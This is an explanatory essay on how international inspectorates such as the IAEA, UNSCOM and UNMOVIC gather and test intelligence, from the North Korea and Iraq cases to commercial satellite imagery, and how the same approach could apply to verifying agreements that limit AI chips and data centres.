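# How an international inspectorate can build its own intelligence analysis, from the IAEA to AI verification

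## What an inspectorate must be able to find out for itself

An inspectorate is an international body that checks whether states keep an agreement. The best known is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states with civilian nuclear programmes do not use them to make weapons. Its inspectors can weigh the uranium in a factory that a government has told them about. Finding a factory that the government has kept secret is harder, and the agency still relies partly on leads that member states' intelligence services choose to share.

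Researchers have proposed similar bodies for artificial intelligence. None exists, so any account of how one would work relies on proposals, prototypes and public research. The nuclear record is the longest available for comparison, and it includes failures.

### The IAEA and its safeguards

States founded the IAEA in 1957. It has 181 member states and about 2,500 employees, according to CNN's *Nuclear Power/IAEA Fast Facts* (2026). Its Board of Governors, made up of 35 member states, takes the formal decisions, including whether a state has broken its obligations. Those obligations come mostly from the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 1970, under which states without nuclear weapons accept international checks on their nuclear material.

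The IAEA calls these checks safeguards and defines them as technical measures that allow it to "independently verify" a state's commitment not to divert nuclear material to weapons. The verification is more independent in one half of the job than in the other.

The everyday work resembles an audit. A state submits a declaration, its formal report of the sites, materials or equipment that the agreement covers. Inspectors compare the operator's books with the declaration, measure the material, and leave seals and cameras so that nobody can move it unnoticed between visits. As von Knebel explains in *Case Study*, a history of safeguards with lessons for AI, the agency sets the degree of scrutiny by the "significant quantity", roughly enough material to make a bomb. In 2025 the agency carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in the field and checked more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's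 *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

### Correct and complete

A state's declaration can misstate what it lists or leave something out, so the IAEA's training slides give the agency two tasks. It verifies that the declaration is correct, which supports the claim that nobody has diverted declared material, and that it is complete, which supports the claim that no undeclared material exists. The VCDNP (2024), a research centre in Vienna, traces both tasks to one paragraph of the standard safeguards agreement. That paragraph covers "all" nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities, whether or not the state has reported it.

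Checking that a state's declaration is correct is easier than checking that it is complete, because the inspectors know where to go. Suppose a state reports 500 kilograms of uranium at one plant. The inspectors go there and weigh it. If they find only 480, the operator must explain the missing 20. To establish completeness, they would need to reach a conclusion about every other building in the country, most of which they have no routine right to enter. A single undeclared site (one that the agreement required the state to report but that it did not) would make the declaration incomplete, and no number of clean visits can prove that none exists. So the inspectors need information to identify which building to visit before they travel.

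For two decades the IAEA concentrated in practice on declared facilities, until Iraq's secret weapons programme came to light in 1991. Von Knebel notes that, by the standards of 1990, Iraq had in theory complied in full. According to a US Department of Energy timeline, the Board reaffirmed in 1995 that safeguards should check that states' declarations are complete as well as correct. The Additional Protocol, a voluntary supplement to the standard safeguards agreement, now gives the agency more information and access to more locations.

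Even with the protocol, establishing that a state has declared everything takes years. In 2024, according to the IAEA, 137 states had both the standard agreement and the protocol in force. For 75 of them, the agency concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use. For another 61, it could conclude this only about declared material, because it was still evaluating whether anything undeclared existed. A year later, the EU (2026), in a statement to the Board, again counted 75 states, with 63 under evaluation. Single cases can take much longer. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) covers undeclared material and activities at three Iranian locations. The agency judged that all three had belonged to a secret programme that lasted until the early 2000s, and it was still waiting for a credible explanation.

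Checking what a state has declared can fail too, if the state does not cooperate. The EU statement says that in 2025 Iran's lack of cooperation left the agency unable to verify highly enriched uranium that Iran had previously declared. An article in the IAEA's own bulletin says that no one can deal effectively with the problem of completeness without "a high level of co-operation with the State". An inspectorate with excellent satellite images but no right of entry would know which sites to inspect but would have to guess what was inside them.

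### Five things a body can own or borrow

The capacity to look for omissions has five components, and a body may own some of them and borrow or buy the others.

Sensors are devices that record something, such as a camera in a storage hall, a satellite or a seismometer. Access to data means having the right or the money to obtain what others have recorded, such as images, customs records and company accounts. Analysts interpret all this. Laboratories measure physical samples, including dust that inspectors wipe from surfaces to look for traces of nuclear material, a method called environmental sampling. The last component is judgement, which means deciding whether the evidence supports a finding.

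Existing bodies combine these approaches. The IAEA maintained nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras of its own in 2025, and Xinhua reports that it also bought more than 2,800 images from companies' satellites that year. Monitoring for nuclear tests relies more on dedicated sensors. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes the international network it uses, which has about 300 stations that detect the acoustic waves and airborne particles an explosion releases.

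A treaty alone can confer judgement on a body, even one that borrows the other four components. Suppose a government shows the IAEA a photograph, taken by its own satellite, of an unlisted building in a neighbouring country. The government's analysts have labelled the ventilation stacks, its agents have collected dust at the fence, and its national laboratory has found enriched uranium in the dust. The head of the agency reports the matter, and the Board votes that the neighbour has broken its agreement. The Board has made its own judgement, but nobody at the agency could have known if the dust had come from somewhere else.

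### What dependence costs

A tip is information that a state gives an inspectorate about another state. Baker writes that the IAEA looks for secret facilities by combining voluntary tips from national intelligence agencies with analysis of its "own limited information". Because the tips are voluntary, a government can report on a rival and keep quiet about an ally, or hold a tip back until it helps in a negotiation. Even if every tip is true, the foreign policy of the governments that supply them will still influence what the inspectorate learns.

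Intelligence services protect their methods and informants, so they often hand over a conclusion without the material behind it. The inspectorate then cannot tell whether tips from two friendly services rest on two sources or on the same defector. Strict corroboration requires independent sources, and an inspectorate cannot establish that the sources are independent without knowing where the tips came from. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) counts national intelligence among six main ways to check an AI agreement, but notes that it is "harder for third parties to verify", and an inspectorate is a third party. The problem is milder for some kinds of data. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, favours electricity records partly because governments regard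 them as less sensitive than other intelligence and can share them more readily.

An accused state can also ignore the evidence and attack the informant. This defence matters because the IAEA, as von Knebel points out, has very little power of its own and must refer serious cases to the UN Security Council for sanctions. A finding therefore has an effect only if it convinces other governments, some of which distrust the state that supplied the tip. If the agency bought its images on the open market and its own staff took the samples, the accused government can still call the inspectors biased, but it cannot dismiss the evidence just by saying that it came from an enemy.

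### The case for using what states offer

Sceptics of independence point to an inspectorate's limited resources. Large powers have spies, intercepted communications and military satellites, and no inspectorate will ever match them. In one year of the Covid pandemic, the IAEA's safeguards staff numbered 858 for the whole world, with a regular budget of €152 million and €26 million in extra contributions. A body of that size would do badly if it tried to duplicate the work of intelligence services, and the money might buy more if it went to inspectors on the ground.

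The historical record partly supports the sceptics. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) recounts that Soviet objections ruled out on-site inspection during the Cold War, so the arms control agreements of the early 1970s relied on national technical means, the satellites and other collection systems that a state owns and uses to check on others. No international body took part, and by most accounts both sides largely complied. The IAEA's record also looks better than its dependence would suggest. Baker finds no known major failure in the strongest version of its system, which includes the Additional Protocol and makes use of tips. The failures he lists occurred mainly under the older system, which concentrated on declared facilities.

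This is a good argument for accepting tips, but a weaker one against an inspectorate building any capacity of its own. Baker's tally covers only a few known attempts at serious violation, and it can't include secret sites that nobody found. The Cold War comparison is also less apt than it seems, because the United States and the Soviet Union each trusted its own satellites. Most members of a worldwide agreement have no such satellites and would have to take the word of a great power, possibly an unfriendly one.

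Testing a tip takes much less work than producing one. With a purchased satellite image, an analyst can check whether the building in an informant's photograph exists, when construction began and whether it has the features the informant describes. An inspectorate that can make these checks has good reason to accept every tip it is offered. It may also occasionally find a site that no government had an interest in reporting.

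### What an AI agreement might limit

An AI chip is a processor specialised for training or running large AI models. Data centres are buildings that house thousands of these chips, with the power supply and cooling they need. A site that draws 10 megawatts can run roughly 10,000 H100 chips, made by the American company Nvidia, according to the conversion used in *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). Compute is the amount of computation available or used, counted in arithmetic operations. It depends on how many chips there are, how fast they are and how long they run. A training run is the process that produces a model, in which chips process large amounts of data and adjust the model's internal numbers as they go. The largest runs occupy thousands of chips for months.

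Most proposals for AI agreements focus on compute because the other ingredients, data and algorithms, are easy to copy and hard to track. Chips, as the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* observes, are physical objects that inspectors can count, and one company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90% of the most advanced ones. An agreement might limit training runs. Baker gives the example of requiring developers to stop when a model reaches a certain skill at cyberattack. It might require states to register their large data centres and open them to inspection. Or it might limit the stock of chips, with caps on production and a registry of where each chip is. Under any of these rules, states would make declarations that somebody would have to check.

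The distinction between correct and complete declarations also applies to AI. Baker and colleagues split the task into verifying that declared uses of compute follow the rules and verifying that there are no undeclared uses, including hidden data centres. The prospects for verifying declared uses are fair, though far from assured. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) think that states could verify rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort, using purpose-built devices on site and a jointly verified facility to analyse the results. Inspecting AI chips on a military base would risk exposing unrelated secrets, so *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes forbidding governments from putting them there. Inspectors can install devices only in buildings they know about, so they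 need other ways to find hidden data centres.

Finding the other buildings may be harder for chips than it was for uranium. Uranium and plutonium are fairly rare and emit radiation, which in Baker's view makes them unusually easy to track. Chips are numerous and emit nothing as distinctive. Koopmanschap and Barten compare three tasks: preventing the misuse of monitored chips, preventing the diversion of new chips, and finding existing chips that somebody has hidden. They conclude that finding hidden chips becomes unworkable first. If a dangerous model comes to need less compute, a violator can use a smaller site. Smaller sites look more like ordinary buildings, so inspectors have more buildings to check.

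According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the research group Epoch AI has identified sites that house only 15% of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips. A determined search could find more, because Epoch looked only for large sites that it could confirm from public sources. Epoch also traced 15.7 million of the chips to the companies that own them, but knowing who owns a chip does not establish where it is. Some of the remaining 4.5 million chips have no known owner.

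Sales records could narrow the gap. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would oblige manufacturers and distributors to hand over several years of them, on the reasoning that even a classified government programme probably bought its chips through traceable channels. This is plausible, but nobody has tested it on a real secret programme. The inspectorate would also depend on the companies that keep the records. There are few of them, which makes counting chips feasible, but several are in the United States and China, the two countries that an AI agreement would most need to check. An inspectorate could more easily obtain satellite images and open-source information, meaning anything that anyone can collect or buy, but Baker and colleagues class both as less robust supplements to their six main methods.

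## North Korea and Iraq: inspectors who relied on states' intelligence

The IAEA had no satellite imagery unit in 1992, when its inspectors first checked North Korea's nuclear declaration. The inspectors found from their own measurements that the declaration could not be right, but they needed pictures from a government's satellites to find the places that might explain the error.

### North Korea's plutonium and its waste

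North Korea submitted its declaration on 4 May 1992. It listed a nearly finished plant at Yongbyon, the Radiochemical Laboratory. The government said technicians had extracted plutonium there only once, in 1990, when they took a small amount from damaged fuel rods. Extracting plutonium means dissolving used reactor fuel and separating the plutonium out, so each batch leaves liquid waste. Plutonium and waste from the same batch should have matching compositions.

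The inspectors sampled both North Korea's declared plutonium and its waste. Hans Blix, then head of the IAEA, described the results to the UN Security Council in a briefing that the agency has published (IAEA, 1993). The waste's composition implied that some plutonium was undeclared, while the declared plutonium implied waste that the inspectors had not been shown. The analyses also pointed to several extraction campaigns. Blix compared the plutonium and the waste to two mismatched gloves, each of which must have a missing partner. The laboratory could not tell whether the missing plutonium amounted to grams or to the kilograms needed for a bomb.

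North Korea seems not to have known how much a laboratory could learn from dust when it let inspectors wipe surfaces in the plant. In *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a series of conversations recorded by the American national laboratory PNNL, an IAEA official who worked on the case recalls that the agency had only just gained access to environmental sampling, because of its work in Iraq.

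The agency next looked for the waste, which is much harder to hide than plutonium. Blix explained that a few kilograms of plutonium are no bigger than a fist, but each kilogram leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste. The agency used information from what he called "a third party", which North Korea identified as the United States. In September 1992 two agency officials visited a building near the laboratory. Their hosts told them that it had one storey, and they saw only military equipment inside. Satellite pictures taken during construction showed a lower storey, later hidden by landscaping, whose layout strongly suggested waste disposal. Pictures from that autumn showed that what looked like a waste site elsewhere at Yongbyon was being buried. The road to it had disappeared, and there were new trees and shrubs.

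The agency could judge some of this for itself. Its staff knew a waste site at Tuwaitha, outside Baghdad, with a very similar layout. The official in the PNNL recordings says the two were alike because Russia had supplied both. The agency also dropped its suspicion that another location might hold waste, after the September visitors became convinced that nothing nuclear was going on there.

### The pictures in the boardroom

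On 9 February 1993 Blix formally requested a special inspection of the two remaining sites. The standard safeguards agreement allows such an inspection when the information a state provides is inadequate, but the agency had never used this power to inspect an undeclared site. North Korea offered more talks but no access.

Blix then took the matter to the Board, which met in closed session later that month. The staff set out the mismatches in the plutonium and the waste, then showed the satellite pictures. Board members could see the second site change from an open waste area to a patch of planted ground. According to the official in the PNNL recordings, the Board had never before seen a presentation of this kind about a single state. On 25 February, the Board adopted a resolution, without a vote, that called access to the sites "essential and urgent".

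North Korea objected to the source of the pictures. The IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) records that North Korea had already objected in January to the use of third-party information. The agency's team replied that its own samples had cast doubt on the declaration, so it could not ignore information about the sites. On 12 March the government announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It called the intelligence a fabrication by the United States, "a belligerent party", and said that accepting the inspection would legitimise American espionage. The Board found North Korea in non-compliance on 1 April and reported it to the Security Council.

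North Korea could call the pictures forgeries, but its staff had watched the inspectors take the samples, so it needed another explanation for those. In *Letter dated 21 March 1995 from the Permanent Representative*, Pak (1995) circulated a memorandum that said one discrepancy arose because the agency had used an average where the damaged rods needed a separate calculation. It attributed the other to scientists who had poured solution from an early experiment into the waste tank in 1975. The second explanation is not absurd, because Blix had heard during his visit in May 1992 about an experiment in the 1970s that yielded a few grams of plutonium. Samples from the two sites would have helped to test it, but North Korea never allowed the agency to take them, as 38 North's *Satellite Imagery Reveals New Activity at the Old Waste Site at Yongbyon* (2023) recounts.

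The American pictures showed the inspectors where to look and gave the Board a reason to act, but they could not establish what was underground. The agency's own findings were the hardest part of the case for North Korea to dismiss.

### An inspectorate on loan

Inspectors depended on states' intelligence much more in Iraq. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to declare and give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. The IAEA took charge of the nuclear inspections, which uncovered the secret programme that its safeguards had missed. The Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to handle the rest.

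The commission started with almost no resources of its own. Charles Duelfer, a US State Department official who became its deputy chairman in 1993, says in the Yale-UN Oral History Project's *Interview with Charles Duelfer* (2000) that the first staff had no maps. The United States supplied maps, briefings, and a U-2 high-altitude spy plane with its crews. The plane cost the United States about $7 million a year, and the UN paid none of it. Germany lent helicopters and transport aircraft. Governments also seconded and paid almost all of the headquarters staff and inspectors, according to *Observations and Lessons Learned*, a history by UNSCOM's successor, UNMOVIC.

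These loans came with conditions. American officials sometimes showed satellite images to UNSCOM staff but did not let them keep copies. The commission could keep U-2 photographs in New York and sometimes use them for training in Bahrain, but it could not take them into Iraq, where inspectors might have compared them with the actual buildings. On their way to Iraq, inspectors could stop at Gateway, an office in Bahrain run by the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, which offered equipment and secure rooms for planning. Duelfer did not doubt that the four governments learned something from these visits.

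Washington could also delay an operation by not providing help. UNSCOM planned an inspection for November 1995 that relied on American support. When the support did not arrive, Duelfer urged the chairman, the Swedish diplomat Rolf Ekeus, to cancel, partly as a message to Washington. The inspection went ahead the following March.

### What the borrowed intelligence found

Some of the help from states was very good. From 1994, Israeli experts met UNSCOM's specialists to discuss Iraqi missiles. The Israelis also knew how Iraq's security services were organised, and UNSCOM's analysts used this knowledge to begin a model of how those services moved and hid forbidden material, which they tested through inspections. In February 1995, with American help, Duelfer and two colleagues interviewed a former head of Iraqi military intelligence who had fled to northern Iraq. He told them about weapons the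 government had kept and documents that ought to exist.

UNSCOM was better placed to test such reports than the governments that passed them on, because its inspectors had been inside the factories. They could ask an informant to describe the building where he claimed to have worked, or to name his colleagues. Duelfer thought that by 1995 the commission knew more about Iraq's weapons than any government did. He is not a neutral judge, but he is frank about what the commission missed.

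The largest of those omissions was biological weapons. UNSCOM employed no full-time biologist until 1994. Its staff then found, in suppliers' data and Iraqi records, that Iraq had bought tons of growth media, the nutrients used to culture bacteria. Hospitals buy growth media by the kilogram. Iraqi officials blamed clerks who did not know how much to order, but in July 1995 they admitted to an offensive biological programme. UNSCOM had made this discovery largely from trade records and its staff's own reasoning. In August 1995 Hussein Kamal, who had directed much of Iraq's weapons work, defected to Jordan. The Iraqi government, unsure what he would reveal, released a large store of documents, and both UNSCOM and the IAEA learned how much they had failed to find.

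The delay over biological weapons also damaged trust on the Iraqi side. American officials had believed before the war that Iraq had anthrax, so the Iraqis could not understand why UNSCOM was not asking about it. According to Duelfer, they assumed that Washington was holding the information back to prolong sanctions. He offers no evidence for this and attributes the delay to the commission being busy with missiles and chemical weapons. But when an inspectorate receives intelligence from a government with a stake in the outcome, it has trouble proving that the government's interests do not explain its failure to ask about something.

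### The eavesdropping

Information also flowed from UNSCOM to governments. When the interviewer asked Duelfer how much of UNSCOM's knowledge reached governments through their nationals on the staff, he answered, "Frankly, a lot." Staff signed a promise not to share information without permission, but he called the system imperfect.

In January 1999, *U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM* (Lippman and Gellman, 1999) cited US and UN officials who said that the United States had monitored the coded radio traffic of Saddam Hussein's security forces, on and off, for nearly three years, using equipment that inspectors had brought into Iraq. In 1996 and 1997 the inspectors carried off-the-shelf scanners, and couriers took the recordings to Britain, Israel and the United States for interpretation. UNSCOM's leaders knew about the operation. They wanted to hear how Iraqi units hid material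 from inspectors, but the same units guarded Saddam. American officials conceded that they had received intelligence from the inspections. In *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied* (Lippman and Goshko, 1999), they called it a by-product and denied any joint effort to overthrow Saddam.

A second allegation is more serious and less certain. UNSCOM had cameras at weapons plants and research sites across Iraq, and from March 1996 it sent their pictures to Baghdad by radio through a chain of relay stations. Gellman (1999) reported that the American technicians who built the relays were intelligence operatives who hid antennas inside them to intercept microwave messages between Iraqi commanders and their troops. These messages had military value for the United States but little to do with forbidden weapons. His sources said that Washington told neither Ekeus nor his successor, the Australian Richard Butler,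 although the CIA informed Duelfer.

Gellman relied on unnamed officials and classified documents. Ekeus did not believe the story, because the relays stood in the open and Iraqi technicians regularly took them apart. The State Department would neither confirm nor deny it. In CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*, a White House spokesman said that everything the United States did was meant to support UNSCOM, but he would not discuss whether the commission had been left uninformed. Vest and Madsen (1999), who accused the United States of using UNSCOM to prepare bombing raids, pointed out that the January press reports hardly agreed on which agencies or techniques were involved. The United States is therefore known to have collected intelligence through an operation that UNSCOM's leaders had accepted, but the evidence for the secret second channel is detailed reporting that has not been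 officially confirmed.

The Arms Control Association wrote in early 1999 that the reports might have "fatally undermined" UNSCOM's credibility. UNSCOM's end also had other causes. Iraq had stopped inspections of new sites in August 1998, months before the reports appeared, and by Duelfer's account the Security Council had been losing its unity since 1996. American and British bombing in December 1998 ended the inspections. But Iraq had long accused the inspectors of spying, and once the reports showed in January 1999 that this was partly true, few governments could argue for sending UNSCOM back.

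### UNMOVIC's attempt at repair

The Security Council replaced UNSCOM in December 1999 with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), and Blix came out of retirement to lead it. The most visible change was that the UN now paid the staff and employed them under its own contracts.

UNMOVIC's designers also separated analysis from operations. At UNSCOM, the same few people had prepared inspections and read the incoming information, and they had little time for the reading. UNMOVIC set up a division to assess inspectors' findings alongside trade data, overhead images and outside information. Staff were supposed to rotate between the two sides, so that analysts would know the sites and inspectors would know what the analysts needed. UNMOVIC admitted that the scheme had "major shortcomings in practice".

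Duelfer doubted that putting experts on UN contracts would stop leaks. He told the Yale-UN Oral History Project that if he suspected a seconded expert, he could call the government concerned and have the person home in two days. A UN employee could appeal, and the only evidence might be a defector's word. He was certain that Iraq had paid at least one person on the UN payroll for information. His argument about discipline is sound, but a manager who can send an American expert home still cannot persuade Iraq that the expert's American salary has no influence on him.

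Political control also limited UNMOVIC. The Washington Institute judged that the founding resolution gave the Security Council more power over UNMOVIC's chairman than it had held over UNSCOM's, so UNMOVIC was more independent of individual governments but more closely tied to the Council as a whole.

The greatest practical gain was in satellite images. UNMOVIC's *Imagery, remote-sensing and geographic information systems* (2004) says that inspectors had once depended heavily on member states for both the images and their interpretation. In 1991 the best commercial images had a resolution of 10 metres, so a 40-metre warehouse would be four pixels long. By 2000 the resolution was 1 metre, and by 2004 it was 60 centimetres, which made the same warehouse more than 60 pixels long. UNMOVIC could now buy a recent image of a site and map its buildings before an inspection, and it could keep monitoring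 the site after its inspectors had left. By comparing images from May 2003 and February 2004, its analysts found that a storage site UNMOVIC had been monitoring had been dismantled and that equipment was missing from other sites.

UNMOVIC continued to accept outside help. Two companies, one American and one French, searched the media for it, and the Washington Institute reports that fewer than 1% of the roughly 100,000 items the American firm collected were relevant. Member states still supplied satellite images, which analysts could compare with an archive of 14,000 pictures. UNMOVIC also took secret intelligence from governments, but tightly controlled who could see it. This protected the sources and the inspectors' reputation, though it could not make the intelligence more accurate. The supply was well organised. *The Lead-up to Renewed Inspections*, part of a US Senate report, describes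 an American team of 12 to 18 people from four intelligence and defence agencies who supported the UN inspections.

### What the tips of 2002–03 were worth

Between their return to Iraq in November 2002 and their departure in March 2003, UNMOVIC's inspectors carried out more than 730 inspections at 411 sites (Aita, 2003, *Blix Says U.N. Weapons Inspections "Produced Little" Prior to War*). Blix never gave a total for the sites that governments had suggested, but he told reporters that his teams had visited "a great many" of them and had found something in only three cases, none involving weapons of mass destruction (Los Angeles Times, 2003). The finds were a stash of nuclear documents, some rocket boosters and several empty warheads designed for chemical weapons, according to an interview published by the IAEA.

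The Iraq Inquiry, the official British investigation of the war, reports that Britain used about 30 pieces of intelligence to give the inspectors leads on 19 sites. UNMOVIC visited seven, examined an eighth in part and surveyed a ninth with ground-penetrating radar, but had not reached the other ten. According to a separate count in the Associated Press' *Inspectors have covered CIA's sites of 'concern'*, by January 2003 inspectors had been to 13 of the places that American and British agencies had described as major "facilities of concern" and had reported no sign of revived weapons work.

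At the time, an empty site could mean either that the tip was wrong or that Iraq had moved the material first, as it had often done in the 1990s. UNMOVIC would not choose between these explanations without evidence. The Iraq Inquiry records that in December 2002 Blix said he could neither confirm nor disprove Iraq's denials, although some governments claimed to have convincing evidence. The Arms Control Association's *What Happened to Saddam's Weapons of Mass Destruction?* quotes him as later finding it puzzling that these governments could have "100 percent confidence about WMD existence, but zero certainty about where they are". The American-led search after the invasion found no stockpiles, so most of the tips had been wrong about whether Iraq had such weapons.

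Governments had been more useful in North Korea, partly because of what the inspectors already knew. The agency's samples from Yongbyon had shown that waste was missing before anyone looked at a satellite picture, so inspectors had a specific question when the tip arrived. In Iraq in 2002, many tips came first, and inspectors had to visit a site to find out whether there was anything to investigate. This was slow, but they had the access that North Korea had refused, so they could discover that a lead was false. A good tip about Yongbyon has gone unconfirmed for more than thirty years because nobody could dig there.

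On 5 February 2003 Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, used satellite images to support his claim to the Security Council that Iraq had been cleaning up sites before inspectors arrived. The IAEA had made a similar charge against North Korea to its Board ten years earlier. This time the inspectorate had its own analysts and its own people on the ground, without which it would have had no standing to object. The Iraq Inquiry notes that on 14 February Blix told the Council that the evidence could be interpreted differently.

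UNMOVIC's most tangible result, which came from outside Blix's list of three, was supervising the destruction of 72 Al Samoud 2 missiles that the UN had prohibited. In the same months, the IAEA found no evidence of a nuclear weapons programme. The Arms Control Association's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003* reports both results, neither of which prevented the invasion in March. SIPRI's *Twenty years ago in Iraq, ignoring the expert weapons inspectors*, written by a former member of the IAEA's team in Iraq, argues that the US and British governments had plenty of information from the inspectors and chose to ignore it.

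## The IAEA's satellite imagery unit

In 1992 the IAEA needed American satellite pictures to find suspected waste sites at Yongbyon. In 2001 it opened a unit in Vienna that buys images from companies and interprets them in-house, so the agency can examine places its inspectors cannot enter. Since June 2025 those places have included Iran's most important nuclear sites.

### Building the unit

The agency's staff learned to work with overhead pictures in Iraq, where they used photographs from American U-2 planes to prepare inspections. One inspector recalls in the PNNL recordings that the staff at first asked governments with satellites for pictures of "capable sites", meaning factories with the industrial capacity to support a weapons programme. In time the agency's own analysts could pick out such factories, but they still relied on governments for the pictures.

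At first, no company sold satellite images detailed enough for the IAEA's work. The American Landsat satellite of 1972 provided the first publicly available images from space, which showed nothing smaller than about 80 metres across (Pabian, 2015, *Commercial Satellite Imagery as an Evolving Open-Source Verification Technology*). France's SPOT-1 reached 10 metres in 1986, which let an analyst notice the construction of a large nuclear complex but not tell much about the individual buildings. In the late 1990s, researchers carried out feasibility studies for the agency, in which they tested commercial images on safeguards problems and examined what expertise the work would need.

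The American satellite Ikonos went into orbit on 24 September 1999. *Space-Borne Remote Sensing Data Capabilities to Support Safeguards Needs* (Lafitte, Johnson and colleagues, 2021), a paper by five IAEA staff members, describes it as the first commercial satellite suited to safeguards work, because it was the first to deliver images sharper than one metre. CORONA, the American spy satellite programme that ended in 1972, had reached 1.5 metres. The agency received its first sample of one-metre commercial imagery at the end of 1999.

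Sweden's nuclear inspectorate had meanwhile commissioned a plan under the country's Member State Support Programme, through which states give the IAEA money, equipment, training or staff. In *IAEA Safeguards* (January 2000), Andersson proposed a unit of four experts costing about $1.5 million a year. They would process several hundred images a year and complete three dossiers a week, which works out at roughly $10,000 a dossier. A three-person unit would cost $0.9 million a year and a five-person unit $1.7 million. In the four-person unit, one expert would write dossiers, one would build up reference information, one would monitor known sites, and one would run the image database. Andersson also considered the risks that somebody could tamper with a purchased image before it reached Vienna, and that a supplier could learn from the IAEA's orders which places it suspected.

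Those figures describe a plan rather than the unit the agency later built, which opened in 2001 as the Satellite Imagery Analysis Unit. Pabian quotes its purpose as an "independent capability" to analyse images and combine them with other sources, which the agency said included information from third parties. So from the start, the agency expected its analysts to check states' tips as well as search for themselves.

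The workload has grown well beyond the Swedish plan. The agency acquired more than 2,800 commercial images in 2025, according to Xinhua, or about 54 a week. Quevenco (2016) reports in *Completing the picture* that the agency acquired 157 images of Japan between the earthquake of 11 March 2011, which led to the Fukushima nuclear accident, and the end of May. Suppliers donated 130 of these through a crisis service. An inspectorate could hardly count on such donations when it investigates a government that the supplier's own government wants to protect.

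Lafitte and colleagues illustrate their paper with images from suppliers in several countries, including Maxar and Planet in the United States, Airbus in Europe and the operators of South Korea's KOMPSAT satellites. They also discuss the free images from Landsat and Europe's Sentinel-2. Governments that license satellite companies can restrict what they sell, so buying from several countries gives the agency some protection.

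Money and staff set a tighter limit. The former Iraq inspector hoped that inspectors would one day be able to visit any facility virtually before they travelled, but said the agency could not afford recent images of every facility or the analysts to study them. Lafitte and colleagues wrote in 2021 that satellites were producing more images than the agency could buy, store or examine. Analysts used to study each image in full, including a wide area around the site of interest, and sometimes found things nobody had asked about. Lafitte and colleagues expect the volume of images to force analysts to switch to "focused analysis" of selected places, but they want a new system that still allows for chance discoveries. Software that flags changes might help. Without it, an agency that looks only where it already has questions will find fewer undeclared sites.

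### What different images can show

Spatial resolution is the smallest separation at which a sensor can tell two features apart. Sellers usually state it as the width of ground that one pixel covers. At 30 centimetres, the resolution that Maxar's WorldView-3 satellite can deliver, a 4.5-metre car is 15 pixels long. According to Lafitte and colleagues, when the resolution is better than half a metre, analysts can measure heights and volumes and distinguish between cars, shipping containers, and the casks and cylinders that hold nuclear material. They can count the cylinders in a storage yard and notice when the number changes.

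Water in the atmosphere seems to limit the resolution of satellite images to about 15 centimetres. Maxar sells images that its software has sharpened from 30 centimetres to 15. These are easier to read, but the software estimates the extra detail, so an analyst would be unwise to base a finding on a small object that appears only in the sharpened version.

Revisit time is the interval between one chance to photograph a place and the next. A single satellite may take days to return, so operators launch many. Planet had more than 180 satellites in 2021 and advertised up to 12 passes a day over one location. Clouds still obscure some images. In a series that Lafitte and colleagues reproduce, the number of images per day varied between one and eight. Planet's daily images are less sharp than the best available. The agency used them to follow activity at selected sites when the pandemic kept inspectors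 away, and its analysts consulted sharper images to avoid misreading Planet's.

Radar satellites send out microwaves and record the echoes, so they work at night and through cloud. Finer detail means a smaller image area. An image with 25-centimetre detail covers a square 3 kilometres wide, while one covering a square 400 kilometres wide has detail of only 20 to 50 metres. The agency uses radar over large areas to decide where to point a sharper camera. Analysts can also compare two radar images taken from almost the same position to detect very slight disturbances, such as a change in a yard full of uranium cylinders. A related method measures whether the ground has risen or sunk by a few centimetres, or by a few millimetres under ideal conditions. Sinking ground on a hillside can reveal that someone is digging a tunnel beneath it, but not the tunnel's purpose.

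Thermal images record heat, which Lafitte and colleagues call the most relevant sign of industrial activity because plants give off waste heat only when they are working. But for much of their history, thermal sensors have had a coarse resolution of hundreds of metres, so they have been useful mainly for large plants. A small enrichment plant would be a difficult target. In 2021, new companies were advertising much sharper thermal images.

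Other parts of the infrared spectrum help with narrower questions. Near-infrared images show when plants are under stress from pollution or a gas release, and can show damp on the roof of an abandoned workshop. Short-wave infrared helps identify minerals at a mine or water in a waste pond. But any camera records only the outside of a building, so analysts have to infer what happens inside from what goes in, what comes out and what surrounds it.

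### How an analysis proceeds

Suppose a state reports that it has closed a workshop at a declared fuel plant, and the agency wants to know whether anybody still uses it. The image analyst and the agency's nuclear experts first decide which images could show this. Heat would be a good sign of activity, but the workshop may be too small for a thermal sensor to pick out, so they might choose sharp daylight images and look for vehicles.

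The analyst then searches the archives. Old images show what the workshop looked like when it was working. They were taken before anyone asked the question, so the state could not have staged the scene in response. If the archives contain nothing recent, the analyst orders a new image. The sensor, time of day and weather affect how much it will show.

Satellites photograph a site from different angles and in different light. Before comparing two images, the analyst corrects for these differences so that the corner of a building falls on the same spot in both. The analyst then compares the images with the state's site plan. Quevenco describes how the agency does this by drawing its own plan of the buildings from the images. A building missing from the state's plan, or a new extension to a building, needs an explanation.

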